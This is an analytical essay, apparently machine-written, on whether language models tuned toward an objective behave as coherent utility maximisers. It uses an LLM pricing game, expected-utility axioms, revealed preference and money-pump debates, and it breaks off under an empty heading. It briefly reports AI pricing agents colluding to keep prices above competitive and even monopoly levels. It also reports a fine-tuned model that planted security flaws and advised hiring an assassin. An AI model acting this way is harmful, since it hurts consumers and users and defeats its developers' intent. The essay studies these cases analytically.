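# Do language models tuned for a utility function behave as coherent utility maximisers in economic settings?

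## The assumption and the terms needed to judge it

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text. Firms now use these programs to write and to make decisions, such as setting prices. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) note in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have adopted pricing tools built on generative AI.

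To predict the prices that language models will set for competing firms, an economist can treat each model as an agent that maximises its firm's profit. She writes down that profit for every combination of prices the firm and its rivals might charge, then works out which prices such agents would settle on. Economists have long modelled human managers in the same way. Applying the method to a language model also assumes that a designer can give the model its objective. Under this assumption, tuning encodes a utility function (a rule that assigns higher numbers to better outcomes) in the model, and the deployed model then chooses the output with the highest number.

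The picture bundles together four claims:

1. *Installation*: tuning puts a utility function into the model.
2. *Coherence*: the model's choices fit together well enough for some single utility function to represent them, a condition that economists spell out in a short list of axioms.
3. *Maximisation*: the model takes the option that scores highest under the function, and not just a decent or a likely one.
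4. *Fidelity*: the function is the one the designer intended.

These can come apart. A shop that always charges cost plus half makes perfectly coherent choices, and nobody would look for a utility function inside its price list. A model might contain an accurate estimate of profit and still pick its price partly at random, or slip in the arithmetic, in which case installation holds and maximisation fails. A model that a developer tuned on revenue by mistake could maximise revenue flawlessly and fail only on fidelity. (The independence is not complete: a model that always took the top option under one fixed function would be coherent automatically.)

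### A pricing game

Fish and colleagues had language models compete in a standard textbook market. Two firms sell similar products, and each unit costs 1 to make. Customers drift towards the cheaper product without all switching at once. With the experiment's main settings, and prices in the simplest currency unit, firm $i$ sells

$$q_i = 100\cdot\frac{e^{(2-p_i)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}+e^{(2-p_2)/0.25}+1}$$

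units at price $p_i$ and earns a profit of $(p_i-1)\,q_i$. Now cut the market down so that each firm has only two prices to choose from, 1.92 and 1.47. The formula then gives these profits for one firm, rounded; the rival's table is the same with the roles swapped.

| | Rival charges 1.92 | Rival charges 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm charges 1.92 | 34 | 12 |
| Firm charges 1.47 | 37 | 22 |

Each entry is a *payoff*, a number for how much an outcome is worth to a player. A *belief* is the probability a player gives to each move the other might make. The *expected payoff* of a move is its average payoff, weighted by those probabilities. A firm that thinks its rival is equally likely to charge either price expects 23 from charging 1.92 (half of 34 plus half of 12) and 29.5 from charging 1.47. So 1.47 is its *best response*, the move with the highest expected payoff given its belief.

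In this game, a firm's best price doesn't depend on its belief about its rival. If the rival charges 1.92 with probability $p$, the low price earns $22+15p$ and the high price earns $12+22p$. The low price therefore earns $10-7p$ more, which is positive for every probability. Both firms charge 1.47 and earn 22 each. That pair of moves is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that each move is a best response to the other, so neither firm gains by changing its own price alone. Both would prefer the outcome where both charge 1.92 and earn 34 each. Game theorists call a game with this structure a prisoner's dilemma.

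If the firms can set any price, the equilibrium price of the one-period game is about 1.47, and a monopolist who owned both firms would charge about 1.92. An economist who models each pricing agent as maximising its one-period profit should therefore predict a price near 1.47.

In the experiment, Fish and colleagues ran pairs of agents, each built on a 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4, for 300 periods per run. The agents saw past prices and their own sales and profits, but not the demand formula, and could communicate only through their prices. Prices settled above the equilibrium level, and the researchers report the same result with the much newer GPT-5.2.

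High prices can be consistent with the assumption because the game repeats. An agent that maximises long-run profit may keep its price high if it expects its rival to respond to every cut by lowering its own price. The effect of wording is harder to reconcile with the assumption. Fish and colleagues tested two prompts (the written instructions a model receives when it acts) in 21 runs each. Both named long-run profit as the top priority, but one repeated the point about profit, while the other encouraged risky exploration and mentioned that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales. The first prompt led to markedly higher prices, which in some runs exceeded the monopoly level, so lowering them would have raised total profit.

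A defender of the assumption could reply that the second prompt added information and an instruction to explore, so the two sets of agents faced slightly different problems. The point about information is weak, because agents given the first prompt also affirmed, when asked, that undercutting sells more. The point about exploration has some force. Still, the firm's profit function was identical in both treatments, so an economist who had written down only that function could not have told the treatments apart.

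### From text prediction to a tuned model

Developers build a language model in stages, and the stages matter for what "encoding a utility function" could mean.

Training starts with text prediction. The developer splits a huge collection of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and has the model assign a probability to every possible next token. The model's internal numbers, hundreds of billions of them in large models, are then adjusted to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The result is the *base model*. Given half a sentence about the price of umbrellas, it continues the way similar documents tend to.

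Developers then tune the model. In *supervised fine-tuning*, they continue the same prediction training on a much smaller set of example answers, which people have written or selected, so that the model responds to a question instead of extending it. In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces a whole answer, a scoring procedure gives it a number called the reward, and the training program makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. In the September 2025 version of their handbook chapter *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) describe two of several possible sources of the reward: a prediction of how human evaluators would score the answer, and a judgement of how well it fits a list of principles that the developer supplies.

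Training produces a *policy*, a rule that gives each possible output a probability for each input. Suppose a developer tunes a model on the two-price game, with profit as the reward, against a rival that always charges 1.92. At the start the model answers "1.92" with probability 0.6 and "1.47" with probability 0.4. The low price earns 37 and the high price 34, so over many attempts training shifts probability towards the low price. This procedure doesn't copy the numbers 34 and 37 into the model. The network may learn to compute profits, because that helps, or it may just learn to undercut the rival. Undercutting would earn the same reward in training but could lose money in a market with different payoffs.

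*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, a 1995 paper on the theory of rational machines, draws this distinction by placing the utility function outside the agent. The function scores the histories that the agent's actions produce, and so defines the problem the designer has to solve. Some agents contain an explicit copy of the function, but the definition does not require one, so a machine can be judged good or bad by a utility function it does not contain.

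### Four objectives in one pricing agent

"The model's objective" can refer to four different things, and the pricing agent has all of them.

The *designer's payoff* assigns a number to each outcome according to what the person or firm deploying the agent wants. For the firm, it is long-run profit, presumably net of any antitrust fines. The *encoded utility* is the function that training was meant to make the model maximise. Fish and colleagues describe GPT-4 as tuned to maximise expected human satisfaction with its responses. That function does not include profit, and a company other than the firm did the tuning. The *prompted objective* is the goal or payoff rule in the instructions, here to "set prices which maximize the user's profit in the long run". The *revealed utility* is the function that best fits the model's choices.

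Revealed utility is the only one of the four that an outside observer has to infer, and an agent's choices often fit more than one explanation. Suppose an agent charges 1.92 when its rival also charges 1.92. It might be concerned about future profit in a repeated game, or its utility function might add the rival's profit, with some weight $w$, to its own. In the second case, charging 1.92 is worth $34+34w$ and undercutting is worth $37+12w$, so the agent prefers the high price when $w$ exceeds 3/22, about 0.14. To tell which function the agent's choices reveal, the observer needs other situations in which the two explanations predict different prices.

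In AI safety, the *AI Goals Forecast*, a companion to the AI 2027 scenario about the near future of AI, draws a related distinction between the written specification of a system's goals and the goals its developers intend. The two can differ because developers may write down something other than what they want. The forecast's "written specification" covers both guidelines for training and instructions in a prompt. Separating these is useful in economic analysis because a prompt stops applying when the next user writes a different one.

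Confusing the prompted objective with the encoded or revealed utility causes the most trouble in practice. Suppose we give a model the payoff table above and ask which price earns more. If it answers 1.47 with correct arithmetic, it has shown skill at a task. If we then relabel the same numbers as losses, a competent model will answer 1.92, which loses less whatever the rival does. The first answer therefore doesn't show that the model has the utility function in the table, since by the same reasoning the second would show that it has the opposite one.

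Failures on such tasks are equally uninformative about preferences. Hadfield and Koh's September version cites tests in which almost all the models did barely better than guessing at profit-maximisation problems. Those models date from around 2024, and their successors calculate far better, but a higher score on the same tests would still measure competence, not preferences. Competence does matter to the maximisation claim, because an agent that can't find the best price can't reliably choose it.

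One could reasonably reply that a model that faithfully pursues whatever goal the prompt states does have a utility function, one that depends on the prompt. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) take roughly this view in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*. They study how to write rules and rewards for AI agents whose preferences are unknown, and they say that in most settings one must read those preferences as conditional on the agent's instructions, such as an instruction to make a million dollars. This may be enough for an economist who can hold the prompt fixed, but it is a much weaker assumption than the original. A utility function measured under one prompt may not hold under another. In the pricing experiment, two prompts with the same stated goal led to different prices.

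### Who relies on the assumption, and why

Artificial intelligence took its idea of rationality from economics. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making*, Naudé (2023) traces this idea to expected utility theory, which von Neumann and Morgenstern set out in 1944 and Savage extended to subjective probabilities. The theory treats each option as a lottery over outcomes and has the agent choose the one with the highest expected utility. Definitions in AI follow this pattern closely. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, a mathematical account of general-purpose agents, gives the agent the task of maximising its utility, defined as the sum of future rewards. In a 2015 interview with Harvard's School of Engineering and Applied Sciences, the computer scientist David Parkes attributed the exchange of ideas between the two fields to a shared language of utility, probability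 and reasoning about others.

The shared language is also rather loose. Naudé lists reward functions, value functions and loss functions (with the sign reversed) as AI's equivalents of a utility function, and observes that AI writers often use "goal" and "utility function" interchangeably. But a loss function is part of the procedure that trains the network, so calling it the network's utility function already assumes the installation claim. Naudé also quotes the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who predicted in 2008 that self-improving systems "will maintain utility functions which encode their preferences about the world". That comes close to the economist's picture, except that Omohundro's functions encode the system's own preferences, and he was raising the problem of whether these match anything a designer wanted.

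Recent economics papers apply this assumption directly to language models. Lucier and Slivkins (2024), with co-authors, propose that economists model AI as an economic agent whose information and preferences may differ from its user's, rather than only as a technology that lowers costs or improves information. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) goes further and argues that utility maximisation often describes these agents better than it describes people, because developers explicitly train and deploy them to optimise objective functions. Much tuning does optimise an objective function, but that alone doesn't show that the tuned model maximises utility, since training can produce a habit of undercutting rivals' prices as easily as a calculation of profit.

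Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026) state the assumption most explicitly in *Teaming Up with AI*. They write that an AI agent is like the utility maximiser of economics, except that its utility "can be programmed or machine-learned", which allows better control. For paid work, they take that utility to be the user's payment minus the cost of doing the task.

One of their examples shows why the assumption is attractive. A user pays an AI service that secretly routes each request to either a cheap model or an expensive one, and the user wants the expensive one. If the router is assumed to maximise money, contract theory can compute the best payment scheme. The user pays $0.03 for any long response, and inspects any short response, paying $0.47 if it passes. This scheme leaves the user 14% better off than the closest alternative that doesn't adapt to what the user observes. The result depends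 on the router responding to money, and Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen admit that this assumption partly conflates agents with the companies that provide them. Their preliminary evidence has the same weakness. They point to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which did worse on complex tasks after two design changes made it use computation more sparingly. But people at Anthropic chose those settings, so the episode fits a cost-conscious company very well and is no evidence that the model itself prefers money.

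Which of the four claims an economist needs depends on how she reads the word "preferences". Bergemann and colleagues offer three readings. On the literal reading, preferences are whatever training has reinforced, so the installation claim must be true. On the metaphorical reading, they are shorthand for stable choices. Coherence is then enough, and the network's internals don't matter, just as an auctioneer can raise revenue without knowing how bidders' brains work. On the normative reading, preference maximisation is a benchmark that strong systems should approach as they compete in markets, because rivals could exploit an incoherent agent. This last reading is a forecast about selection pressure, so the behaviour of present models can support it only indirectly.

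None of these readings requires fidelity, and Bergemann and colleagues give the human and the agent separate payoff functions from the start. Research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, also focuses its doubts on fidelity. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), researchers typically describe the main worries as a mismatch between the utility function a system has learned and the one humans intended. This description assumes that the system has learned a utility function at all.

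Hadfield and Koh's chapter warns economists not to assume that an AI system pursues the goal its developers intended. Hadfield and Koh accept that developers build AI systems on principles of optimisation, which is also how economists model people. But a developer cannot write a complete reward, just as an employer cannot write a complete contract, so the December 2025 version concludes that although AI agents are optimisers, "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". Their example is a model that researchers fine-tuned to slip security flaws into the code it wrote. The model did so, but it also advised a user with marital troubles to hire an assassin, which it had not done before the fine-tuning.

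Such gaps matter to economists because markets can magnify them. Hadfield and Koh consider AI agents that shop for people but have a slightly wrong idea of what those people like. If the agents' mistakes are independent and average out to zero, and no single buyer moves the price, the mistakes harm only the shoppers whose agents make them. If the agents share a bias, such as favouring one marketplace, prices can stop reflecting what people want, including people who never used an agent.

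## What makes choices coherent

An economist who treats preferences as shorthand for stable choices can say that an agent has preferences if its choices are coherent. Economic theory has exact conditions for coherence, which differ for agents that choose between gambles, agents that spend a budget, and agents that answer the same question differently each time.

### Four axioms and a theorem

The best-known conditions concern *lotteries*, which are probability distributions over outcomes. Write $X \succsim Y$ if the agent likes lottery $X$ at least as much as lottery $Y$. The agent strictly prefers $X$, written $X \succ Y$, if it likes $X$ at least as much as $Y$ but not the other way round. It is indifferent if the relation holds both ways. The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, lists the four axioms behind von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem:

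- *Completeness*: for any two lotteries, $X \succsim Y$ or $Y \succsim X$.
- *Transitivity*: if $X \succsim Y$ and $Y \succsim Z$, then $X \succsim Z$.
- *Independence*: if $X \succ Y$, then $pX+(1-p)Z \succ pY+(1-p)Z$ for every lottery $Z$ and every probability $p$ strictly between 0 and 1.
- *Continuity*: if $X \succ Y \succ Z$, then the agent prefers some mixture of $X$ and $Z$ to $Y$, and prefers $Y$ to some other mixture of $X$ and $Z$. Both mixtures must give $X$ and $Z$ some chance.

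Independence means that mixing the same thing into both options, in the same proportion, never reverses a preference. Many people violate it. They prefer $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, but also prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The second pair of options is the first pair with a 75% chance of nothing mixed into each, so no set of utilities can produce both choices.

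Continuity rules out absolute priorities. A pricing agent violates continuity if it prefers a certain low profit to every gamble between a high profit and breaking the law, however small the chance of breaking the law. Its choices may be sensible and easy to predict, but the theorem doesn't cover them.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function $u$ on outcomes such that

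$$X \succsim Y \quad\text{exactly when}\quad \sum_o P_X(o)\,u(o) \;\ge\; \sum_o P_Y(o)\,u(o),$$

where $P_X(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ in lottery $X$. The function is unique except for its zero point and its unit, like a temperature scale.

That near-uniqueness lets an economist measure utility. For the profits 12, 22 and 37 from the two-price game, she can set the utility of 12 at 0 and the utility of 37 at 1, then vary the odds in a gamble between them until the agent is indifferent between the gamble and a sure 22. If that happens at even odds, 22 has utility 0.5. An agent that cared only about average profit would be indifferent at a 40% chance of 37. If the same procedure gives a profit of 34 a utility of 0.95, the economist can predict a choice she has never observed. A coin flip between 34 and 12 has expected utility 0.475, so the agent should choose a sure 22 instead, even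 though the coin flip has a higher average profit of 23.

*On The Independence Axiom*, a forum essay, points out that independence makes preferences linear in probabilities. An agent that satisfies only the other three axioms can still rank lotteries numerically and pick the top one. But a lottery's number need not be the average of the utilities of its outcomes, so the prediction about the coin flip could fail. Savage's later theorem is similar, but it derives the agent's probabilities as well as its utilities from its preferences.

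### Coherent spending

Much economic behaviour involves no explicit lottery. A buyer with some money sees the prices and picks a bundle of goods. For example, a buyer might shop twice in a market with two goods. At prices (1, 2) she buys 2 units of good one and 4 of good two. At prices (2, 1) she buys 4 units of good one and 2 of good two.

| Bundle | Cost at prices (1, 2) | Cost at prices (2, 1) |
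|---|---|---|
| (2, 4) | 10, her choice | 8 |
| (4, 2) | 8 | 10, her choice |

She spends 10 each time, and the bundle she rejects would have cost 8. If more of a good is always better, no utility function fits both choices. At prices (1, 2), she chooses (2, 4) when she could have afforded (4, 3), which is better than (4, 2), so her choice implies that she ranks (2, 4) above (4, 2). At prices (2, 1), she chooses (4, 2) when she could have afforded (3, 4), which is better than (2, 4), so her choice implies the opposite ranking.

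The *generalised axiom of revealed preference* extends this check to any number of purchases. A bundle $x$ is directly revealed preferred to $y$ if the buyer chose $x$ when $y$ cost no more. It is revealed preferred to $y$ if a chain of such direct comparisons leads from $x$ to $y$. The axiom holds if the buyer never chooses a bundle when another bundle that is revealed preferred to it costs less.

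In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that a finite set of purchases satisfies this condition if and only if some utility function that increases with every good makes each purchase the best affordable one. The proof turns the search for a function into a set of inequalities. For each purchase $t$, with prices $p_t$ and bundle $x_t$, one looks for a utility level $U_t$ and a positive number $\lambda_t$, the value of an extra unit of money, such that

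$$U_s \le U_t + \lambda_t\, p_t\cdot(x_s - x_t)$$

for every pair of purchases. The buyer above would need $U_2 \le U_1 - 2\lambda_1$ and $U_1 \le U_2 - 2\lambda_2$. Adding these gives $0 \le -2(\lambda_1+\lambda_2)$, which is impossible for positive numbers.

Few real buyers pass perfectly, so economists also measure how badly a buyer fails. To calculate Afriat's efficiency index, they shrink every budget by the same factor until the contradictions disappear. Here the factor is 0.8, because with 80% of what she spent, she could only just afford each bundle she rejected. In effect, she could have done as well with a fifth less money.

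Satisfying the axiom can mean very little if the budgets are badly chosen. If the buyer had faced the same prices twice, with 10 to spend and then 20, any two choices that spent the whole budget would have satisfied the axiom, so even a buyer who picked at random would have looked perfectly rational. Satisfying the axiom also doesn't show that the buyer deliberated. A ten-line program that always spends half its money on each good will satisfy it every time, because that rule maximises the product of the two quantities.

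### Coherence with noise

A language model that draws its answer at random from its policy may choose one option today and another tomorrow. Strict tests count every such switch as a contradiction. A *random utility model* is more forgiving. In the simplest kind, each option has a fixed utility, fresh and independent noise from one common distribution is added to each utility at every choice, and the agent picks the highest total. With one particular shape of noise this produces the *logit rule*:

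$$P(A\text{ over }B)=\frac{e^{\beta u(A)}}{e^{\beta u(A)}+e^{\beta u(B)}}$$

At $\beta=0$ the agent chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows it comes closer to always choosing the better option. The customers in Fish and colleagues' pricing game follow this rule with $\beta=4$. AI researchers usually call the rule Boltzmann rationality, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* describes how they rely on it to infer what people want from their choices. The rule implies that the odds of choosing one option over another stay the same whatever other options are available.

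With only two options, the logit rule can fit any choice probability between 0 and 1 by adjusting the gap in utility. Adding a third option makes the rule testable, because the probabilities for two pairs determine the probability for the remaining pair. Suppose an agent picks $A$ over $B$ with probability 0.7 and $B$ over $C$ with probability 0.8. Under the logit rule the odds multiply, so the odds of picking $A$ over $C$ must be $(7/3) \times (4/1) = 28/3$, which is a probability of 28/31, or about 0.90.

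Two weaker conditions don't require an exact formula. Both apply when the agent picks $A$ over $B$, and $B$ over $C$, at least half the time. *Weak stochastic transitivity* then requires it to pick $A$ over $C$ at least half the time. *Strong stochastic transitivity* requires the probability of picking $A$ over $C$ to be at least as high as the larger of the other two probabilities. In the example, the weak condition requires at least 0.5 and the strong condition at least 0.8. An agent that picks $A$ over $C$ with probability 0.6 therefore meets the weak condition but not the strong one. At 0.4 it meets neither, and it picks $A$ over $B$, $B$ over $C$, and $C$ over $A$ more often than not.

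Any model with a fixed ranking and the same independent noise on every option satisfies the strong condition, so a failure is evidence against that model, but not always evidence that the chooser is foolish. For example, someone torn between holidays in Rome and Kyoto might pick Rome half the time. She would almost always pick Rome with a free coffee over Rome without one, say 99% of the time, but the coffee would hardly affect her choice between Rome and Kyoto. The strong condition requires her to pick Rome with coffee over Kyoto at least 99% of the time, which is unreasonable. The noise shrinks when two options are nearly identical and easy to compare, but the model assumes it is the same for every comparison.

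Failures of the weak condition are more serious, though they can occur even when the underlying preferences are coherent. For example, a model might imitate one of three people at random each time it answers, where these people rank the options $A, B, C$, then $B, C, A$, then $C, A, B$. Each person is coherent, yet the model picks $A$ over $B$, $B$ over $C$ and $C$ over $A$, each two times out of three. No single ranking describes these choices, so an economist would do better to model them with three.

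Estimated choice probabilities also have sampling error. After 100 repetitions, an estimate near 0.8 has a standard error of 0.04, so an observed 0.76 where the strong condition requires 0.8 is not evidence of a violation.

### The argument from exploitation

All these conditions describe a property that an agent might simply lack. A long-running argument in AI safety holds that capable agents can't lack it for long. If it worked, it would support the expectation, which Bergemann and colleagues discuss, that competition in markets will push AI agents towards utility maximisation. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2019), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, gives one of its best-known versions. The steps are roughly these:

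1. If an agent's preferences violate the axioms, some series of offers will leave it worse off by its own lights than it needed to be.
2. Capable agents avoid such losses, because they notice them or because training and competition remove agents that don't.
3. So capable agents satisfy the axioms.
4. An agent that satisfies the axioms chooses as if it maximised expected utility.
5. An agent that maximises expected utility pursues goals, with all that follows from that, such as gathering resources.

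The evidence for the first step comes from *money pumps*. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, imagines a job candidate in 1955 with three possible contracts. A full professorship pays $5,000, an associate professorship $5,500 and an assistant professorship $6,000. She prefers full to associate and associate to assistant, because in each case the more prestigious post pays only $500 less. But she prefers assistant to full, because a $1,000 difference matters more to her than the prestige. She starts with the full professorship and swaps it for the assistant post, then the associate post, then the full professorship, paying the dean $20 for each swap. She ends up with her original contract and has lost $60.

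A candidate who knows the dean's plan can escape the simple pump. She can see that if she takes the associate post, she will then pay to return to the full professorship, so she stops at the assistant post, which she prefers to her original contract minus the bribes. Gustafsson accepts this, but builds another pump that works on people who plan ahead. The dean now asks for $20 at the start, in return for which she keeps the full professorship and hears no more offers. If she refuses, he will offer the associate post, and if she refuses that, the assistant post. She reasons backwards. At the last offer, she would take the assistant post over the full professorship. She prefers the associate post to the assistant post, so she would accept the associate post when he offered it. Her choice at the start is therefore between the associate post and the full professorship minus $20. She prefers the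 full professorship even at that price, so she pays $20 to keep a contract she already had.

The classic money pump is a good argument against strict cycles, but it covers less of transitivity than it seems to. Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, notes that it leaves out other failures, such as preferring $A$ to $B$ while being indifferent between $B$ and $C$ and between $C$ and $A$. An earlier paper by Gustafsson tried to cover these cases by replacing the options with lotteries. Mongin adds that philosophers dispute both whether cyclical preferences expose an agent to exploitation and whether such exposure makes the agent irrational.

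Even where a money-pump argument works, it doesn't determine what an agent should prefer. In Yudkowsky's example, a customer can rank three pizza toppings consistently in at least six ways, and any of these rankings stops the customer from paying for a series of trades that leads back to the original topping. A pricing agent could likewise be coherent while maximising its rival's profit.

### Any behaviour maximises something

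The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, attacks the last step. He shows that "maximises expected utility" can be true of anything. Take any policy that picks an action $a$ after each history $h$ of observations and past actions, and define

$$U(h,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the policy picks } a \text{ after } h,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

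The policy earns 1 at every step, which is the most any policy can earn, so it maximises $U$. The same construction works for a robot that only twitches and for an agent that always chooses the action whose name starts with "A". It also works for a pricing agent, because any prices it sets over 300 periods maximise the function that gives a point for setting exactly those prices.

Shah's construction makes the theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern look empty because Shah assumes that the agent's outcomes are whole histories and that its actions lead to them with certainty. Under these assumptions, the axioms of independence and continuity constrain little because they concern probabilities. Completeness constrains little because a complete ranking can always put the chosen history at the top. Transitivity doesn't constrain the agent's choices either, because no complete history occurs twice.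 Even the job candidate looks coherent if she most prefers the history in which she gives the dean $60.

The axioms constrain choices far more if outcomes are snapshots of the world, such as a firm's bank balance at the end of the year. But an agent might care how it earned the money, or whether it kept its promises on the way, and a snapshot leaves those out. Shah sees no reason to assume that an AI system's utility function would depend only on snapshots.

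Gustafsson faces the same problem, because a candidate could say that a contract she paid for differs from the same contract for free. He therefore counts two outcomes as different only if it can be rational to care about the difference. This rules out that reply, but it relies on a prior judgement about what an agent may reasonably care about, which can't be derived from the mathematics.

Shah's critics mostly accept the construction but dispute its importance. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019) calls the argument technically sound but says it misses an important connection between coherence and pursuing goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies that coherence arguments still identify a pressure toward goal-directed behavior, even if they don't prove where every agent must end up. An agent that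 cares about outcomes and chooses inconsistently does worse by its own standards, so it has a reason to change.

Another common reply is that training would remove any preference for circular histories, because a developer who scores results will penalise a system that runs in circles. That is plausible for tasks where circling lowers reward. But it is an empirical claim, not a theorem, and it depends on what developers score and how well the training carries over to new settings. It is doubtful that the training will carry over well, as with the pricing agent that learns only to undercut its rival.

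Shah thought people might well build goal-directed AI. He also expected that a system that explicitly represents and maximises a utility function would usually behave as if it had goals, because a function simple enough to write down tends to describe a goal. But he argued that neither conclusion follows from intelligence and coherence alone.

### Agents with gaps in their preferences

Thornley objects to the first step. People who make the exploitation argument often cite "coherence theorems" that supposedly show that an agent must either maximise expected utility or choose dominated strategies, which are worse for it than an available alternative in some way and better in none. Thornley examines these theorems and finds that none shows this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Savage's don't involve losses. Dutch book arguments do involve guaranteed losses, but they constrain an agent's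 beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest, since it shows that a policy avoids being dominated only if it maximises expected utility for some probabilities, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

Completeness matters because an agent can lack a preference between two options for two reasons. It may be indifferent, as between two pots of $10, in which case adding a dollar to one pot makes it prefer that pot. Or it may have what Thornley calls a *preferential gap*. For example, it may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album, and still have none after a dollar is added to the egg. An observer who sees only the choice between egg and album can't tell a gap from indifference. She has to improve one option slightly and see whether the agent now prefers it, as with the coffee in Rome.

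In 1962 Robert Aumann showed that an agent can violate completeness, satisfy versions of the other axioms and still have a limited utility function. If the agent strictly prefers one lottery to another, the preferred lottery has the higher expected utility, but the agent doesn't always prefer the lottery with higher expected utility. Truman Bewley attributed some gaps in preferences to uncertainty about probabilities. Suppose a new product earns a firm 10 if demand is high and loses 5 if it is low, and the firm's agent will say only that the chance of high demand is between 20% and 60%. The expected profit is then between −2 and 4. In Bewley's model the agent prefers one option only if that option does better under every probability in the range, so the agent ranks the launch neither above nor below doing nothing. A subsidy of 1 for launching doesn't change that, because the expected profit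 could still be negative. Bewley added that such an agent stays with the status quo until it finds an option it prefers.

A gap in its preferences can cost an agent money. Suppose it starts with the egg and swaps it for the album, which it may do because it prefers neither. It may then swap the album for the egg minus a dollar, leaving it a dollar worse off than if it had kept the egg. But its preferences don't force it to make both swaps, and Thornley suggests a rule that prevents the loss: the agent never chooses anything strictly worse than an option it has already turned down. After giving up the egg, it therefore refuses the egg minus a dollar and keeps the album. Thornley proves that an agent can always follow this rule without acting against a preference if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows the offers in advance and it can reason backwards.

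Bewley's cautious agent protects itself differently, by trading only for something it strictly prefers. Thornley notes that this rule, which the AI safety researcher John Wentworth also proposed, can make the agent miss a gain. If the agent has the egg and can trade it for the album, then trade the album for the egg plus a dollar, it refuses the first trade because it doesn't strictly prefer the album to the egg, and so it misses the dollar.

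Gustafsson answers that what is rational at each point depends only on the options still ahead. Once the agent holds the album, the egg it gave up is irrelevant, so it can't be irrational to take the egg minus a dollar. But the two swaps together are irrational, so the first must be the mistake. He concludes that rational agents must refuse such first swaps in general, and uses this requirement to construct a money pump that forces an agent with preference gaps to pay.

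This argument is serious as a claim about ideal rationality but weaker as a prediction about machines, because the prediction also requires that capable systems ignore their past choices. A language model's input normally includes the conversation so far, so its choices can easily depend on what it has already turned down. If Thornley is right about completeness, the problem extends to Gustafsson's money-pump arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity, which all assume completeness.

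Thornley's title drew complaints. One critic, commenting on the post, objected that the cited results are obviously theorems about coherence, whatever they leave out, and challenged him to describe a powerful and economically useful system with incomplete preferences that wouldn't be plainly stupid. The objection to the title is mostly about wording. The challenge is fair, but it doesn't look impossible to meet. A purchasing agent could compare offers on price and delivery time, and ask its user to choose whenever neither offer is better on both. Its preferences would be incomplete, and it would be useful because it left those choices to the user.

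Some theorems do derive expected utility from premises about behaviour. The forum post *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* sets out premises about choices in decision trees that hold if and only if behaviour maximises expected utility. One premise is that the agent's rule covers every logically possible finite tree. Another is that a small change in the odds never makes an acceptable option abruptly unacceptable. The pricing agent with an absolute ban on lawbreaking would violate this second premise. A commenter on the post, quoting another essay, says such arguments show only that an observer could model the agent's behaviour as expected-utility maximisation, not that the agent must calculate that way.

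*Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima*, a forum post from April 2026, and the related conference paper *Savage Without Monotonicity* (2026) also challenge the link between coherence and avoiding losses, but from the other direction. They argue that an expected-utility maximiser can be indifferent to a free improvement. Savage's framework allows an event with positive probability to consist of infinitely many pieces that each have probability zero. If the outcome improves on every piece, by amounts that shrink towards zero, the agent is better off wherever the event happens, yet its expected utility stays the same. The example needs infinitely many cases, so it doesn't matter in practice for a pricing agent, but it undermines the claim that maximising expected utility is the same as never accepting a dominated option.

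The exploitation argument therefore gives a capable agent some reason to avoid obvious cycles in its preferences over things it cares about. It doesn't show that the agent will have complete preferences, or that an economist could use the utility function that fits its behaviour.

### When a utility function explains something

Every pattern of behaviour fits some utility function, so a fit alone is not evidence of coherence. A useful utility function has to be simple, fixed in advance and able to predict new choices.

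One answer in the forum discussion *Does a LLM have a utility function?* sensibly suggests testing whether the function compresses the description of the agent's decisions. If 100 utilities reproduce nearly all of an agent's choices between the 4,950 possible pairs of 100 outcomes, they are a useful summary of its behaviour. Shah's function compresses nothing, because writing it down means listing every choice. But this kind of simplicity has limits as a guide. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites a result by Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) that even a preference for simpler models can't rule out the idea that people are trying to *minimise* the satisfaction of their preferences. Similarly, an agent that maximises profit makes the same choices as one that hates profit but always picks the option it likes least. The difference matters to someone who wants to know the agent's goals, but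 not to an economist forecasting prices.

Fixing the utility function in advance includes fixing what counts as an outcome. An economist might define outcomes by the firm's profit. If the agent then chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, she can't defend the claim that it maximises utility by treating profit under one prompt as a different good from profit under another, unless she made that distinction before looking at the data.

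Prediction is the hardest requirement to meet without a coherent utility function. The earlier agent that matches its rival's price of 1.92 may be protecting its future profit, or it may put some weight, say 0.2, on the rival's profit. These explanations predict different prices if the agent is told that the next period is the last and that the rival's price is fixed at 1.92. An agent that cares only about its own profit, now or later, should cut its price to 1.47 and earn 37 instead of 34. An agent that puts a weight of 0.2 on the rival's profit should stay at 1.92, because it values that outcome at 40.8 and the outcome of cutting to 1.47 at 39.4.

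## What text prediction and tuning produce

Text prediction and reward tuning each optimise a known quantity, so an economist can work out what a perfectly trained model would do before observing any of its choices. Text prediction would produce a set of probabilities that don't reflect any ranking of outcomes. The usual form of reward tuning would produce a compromise between those probabilities and the reward.

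### Probabilities without a ranking

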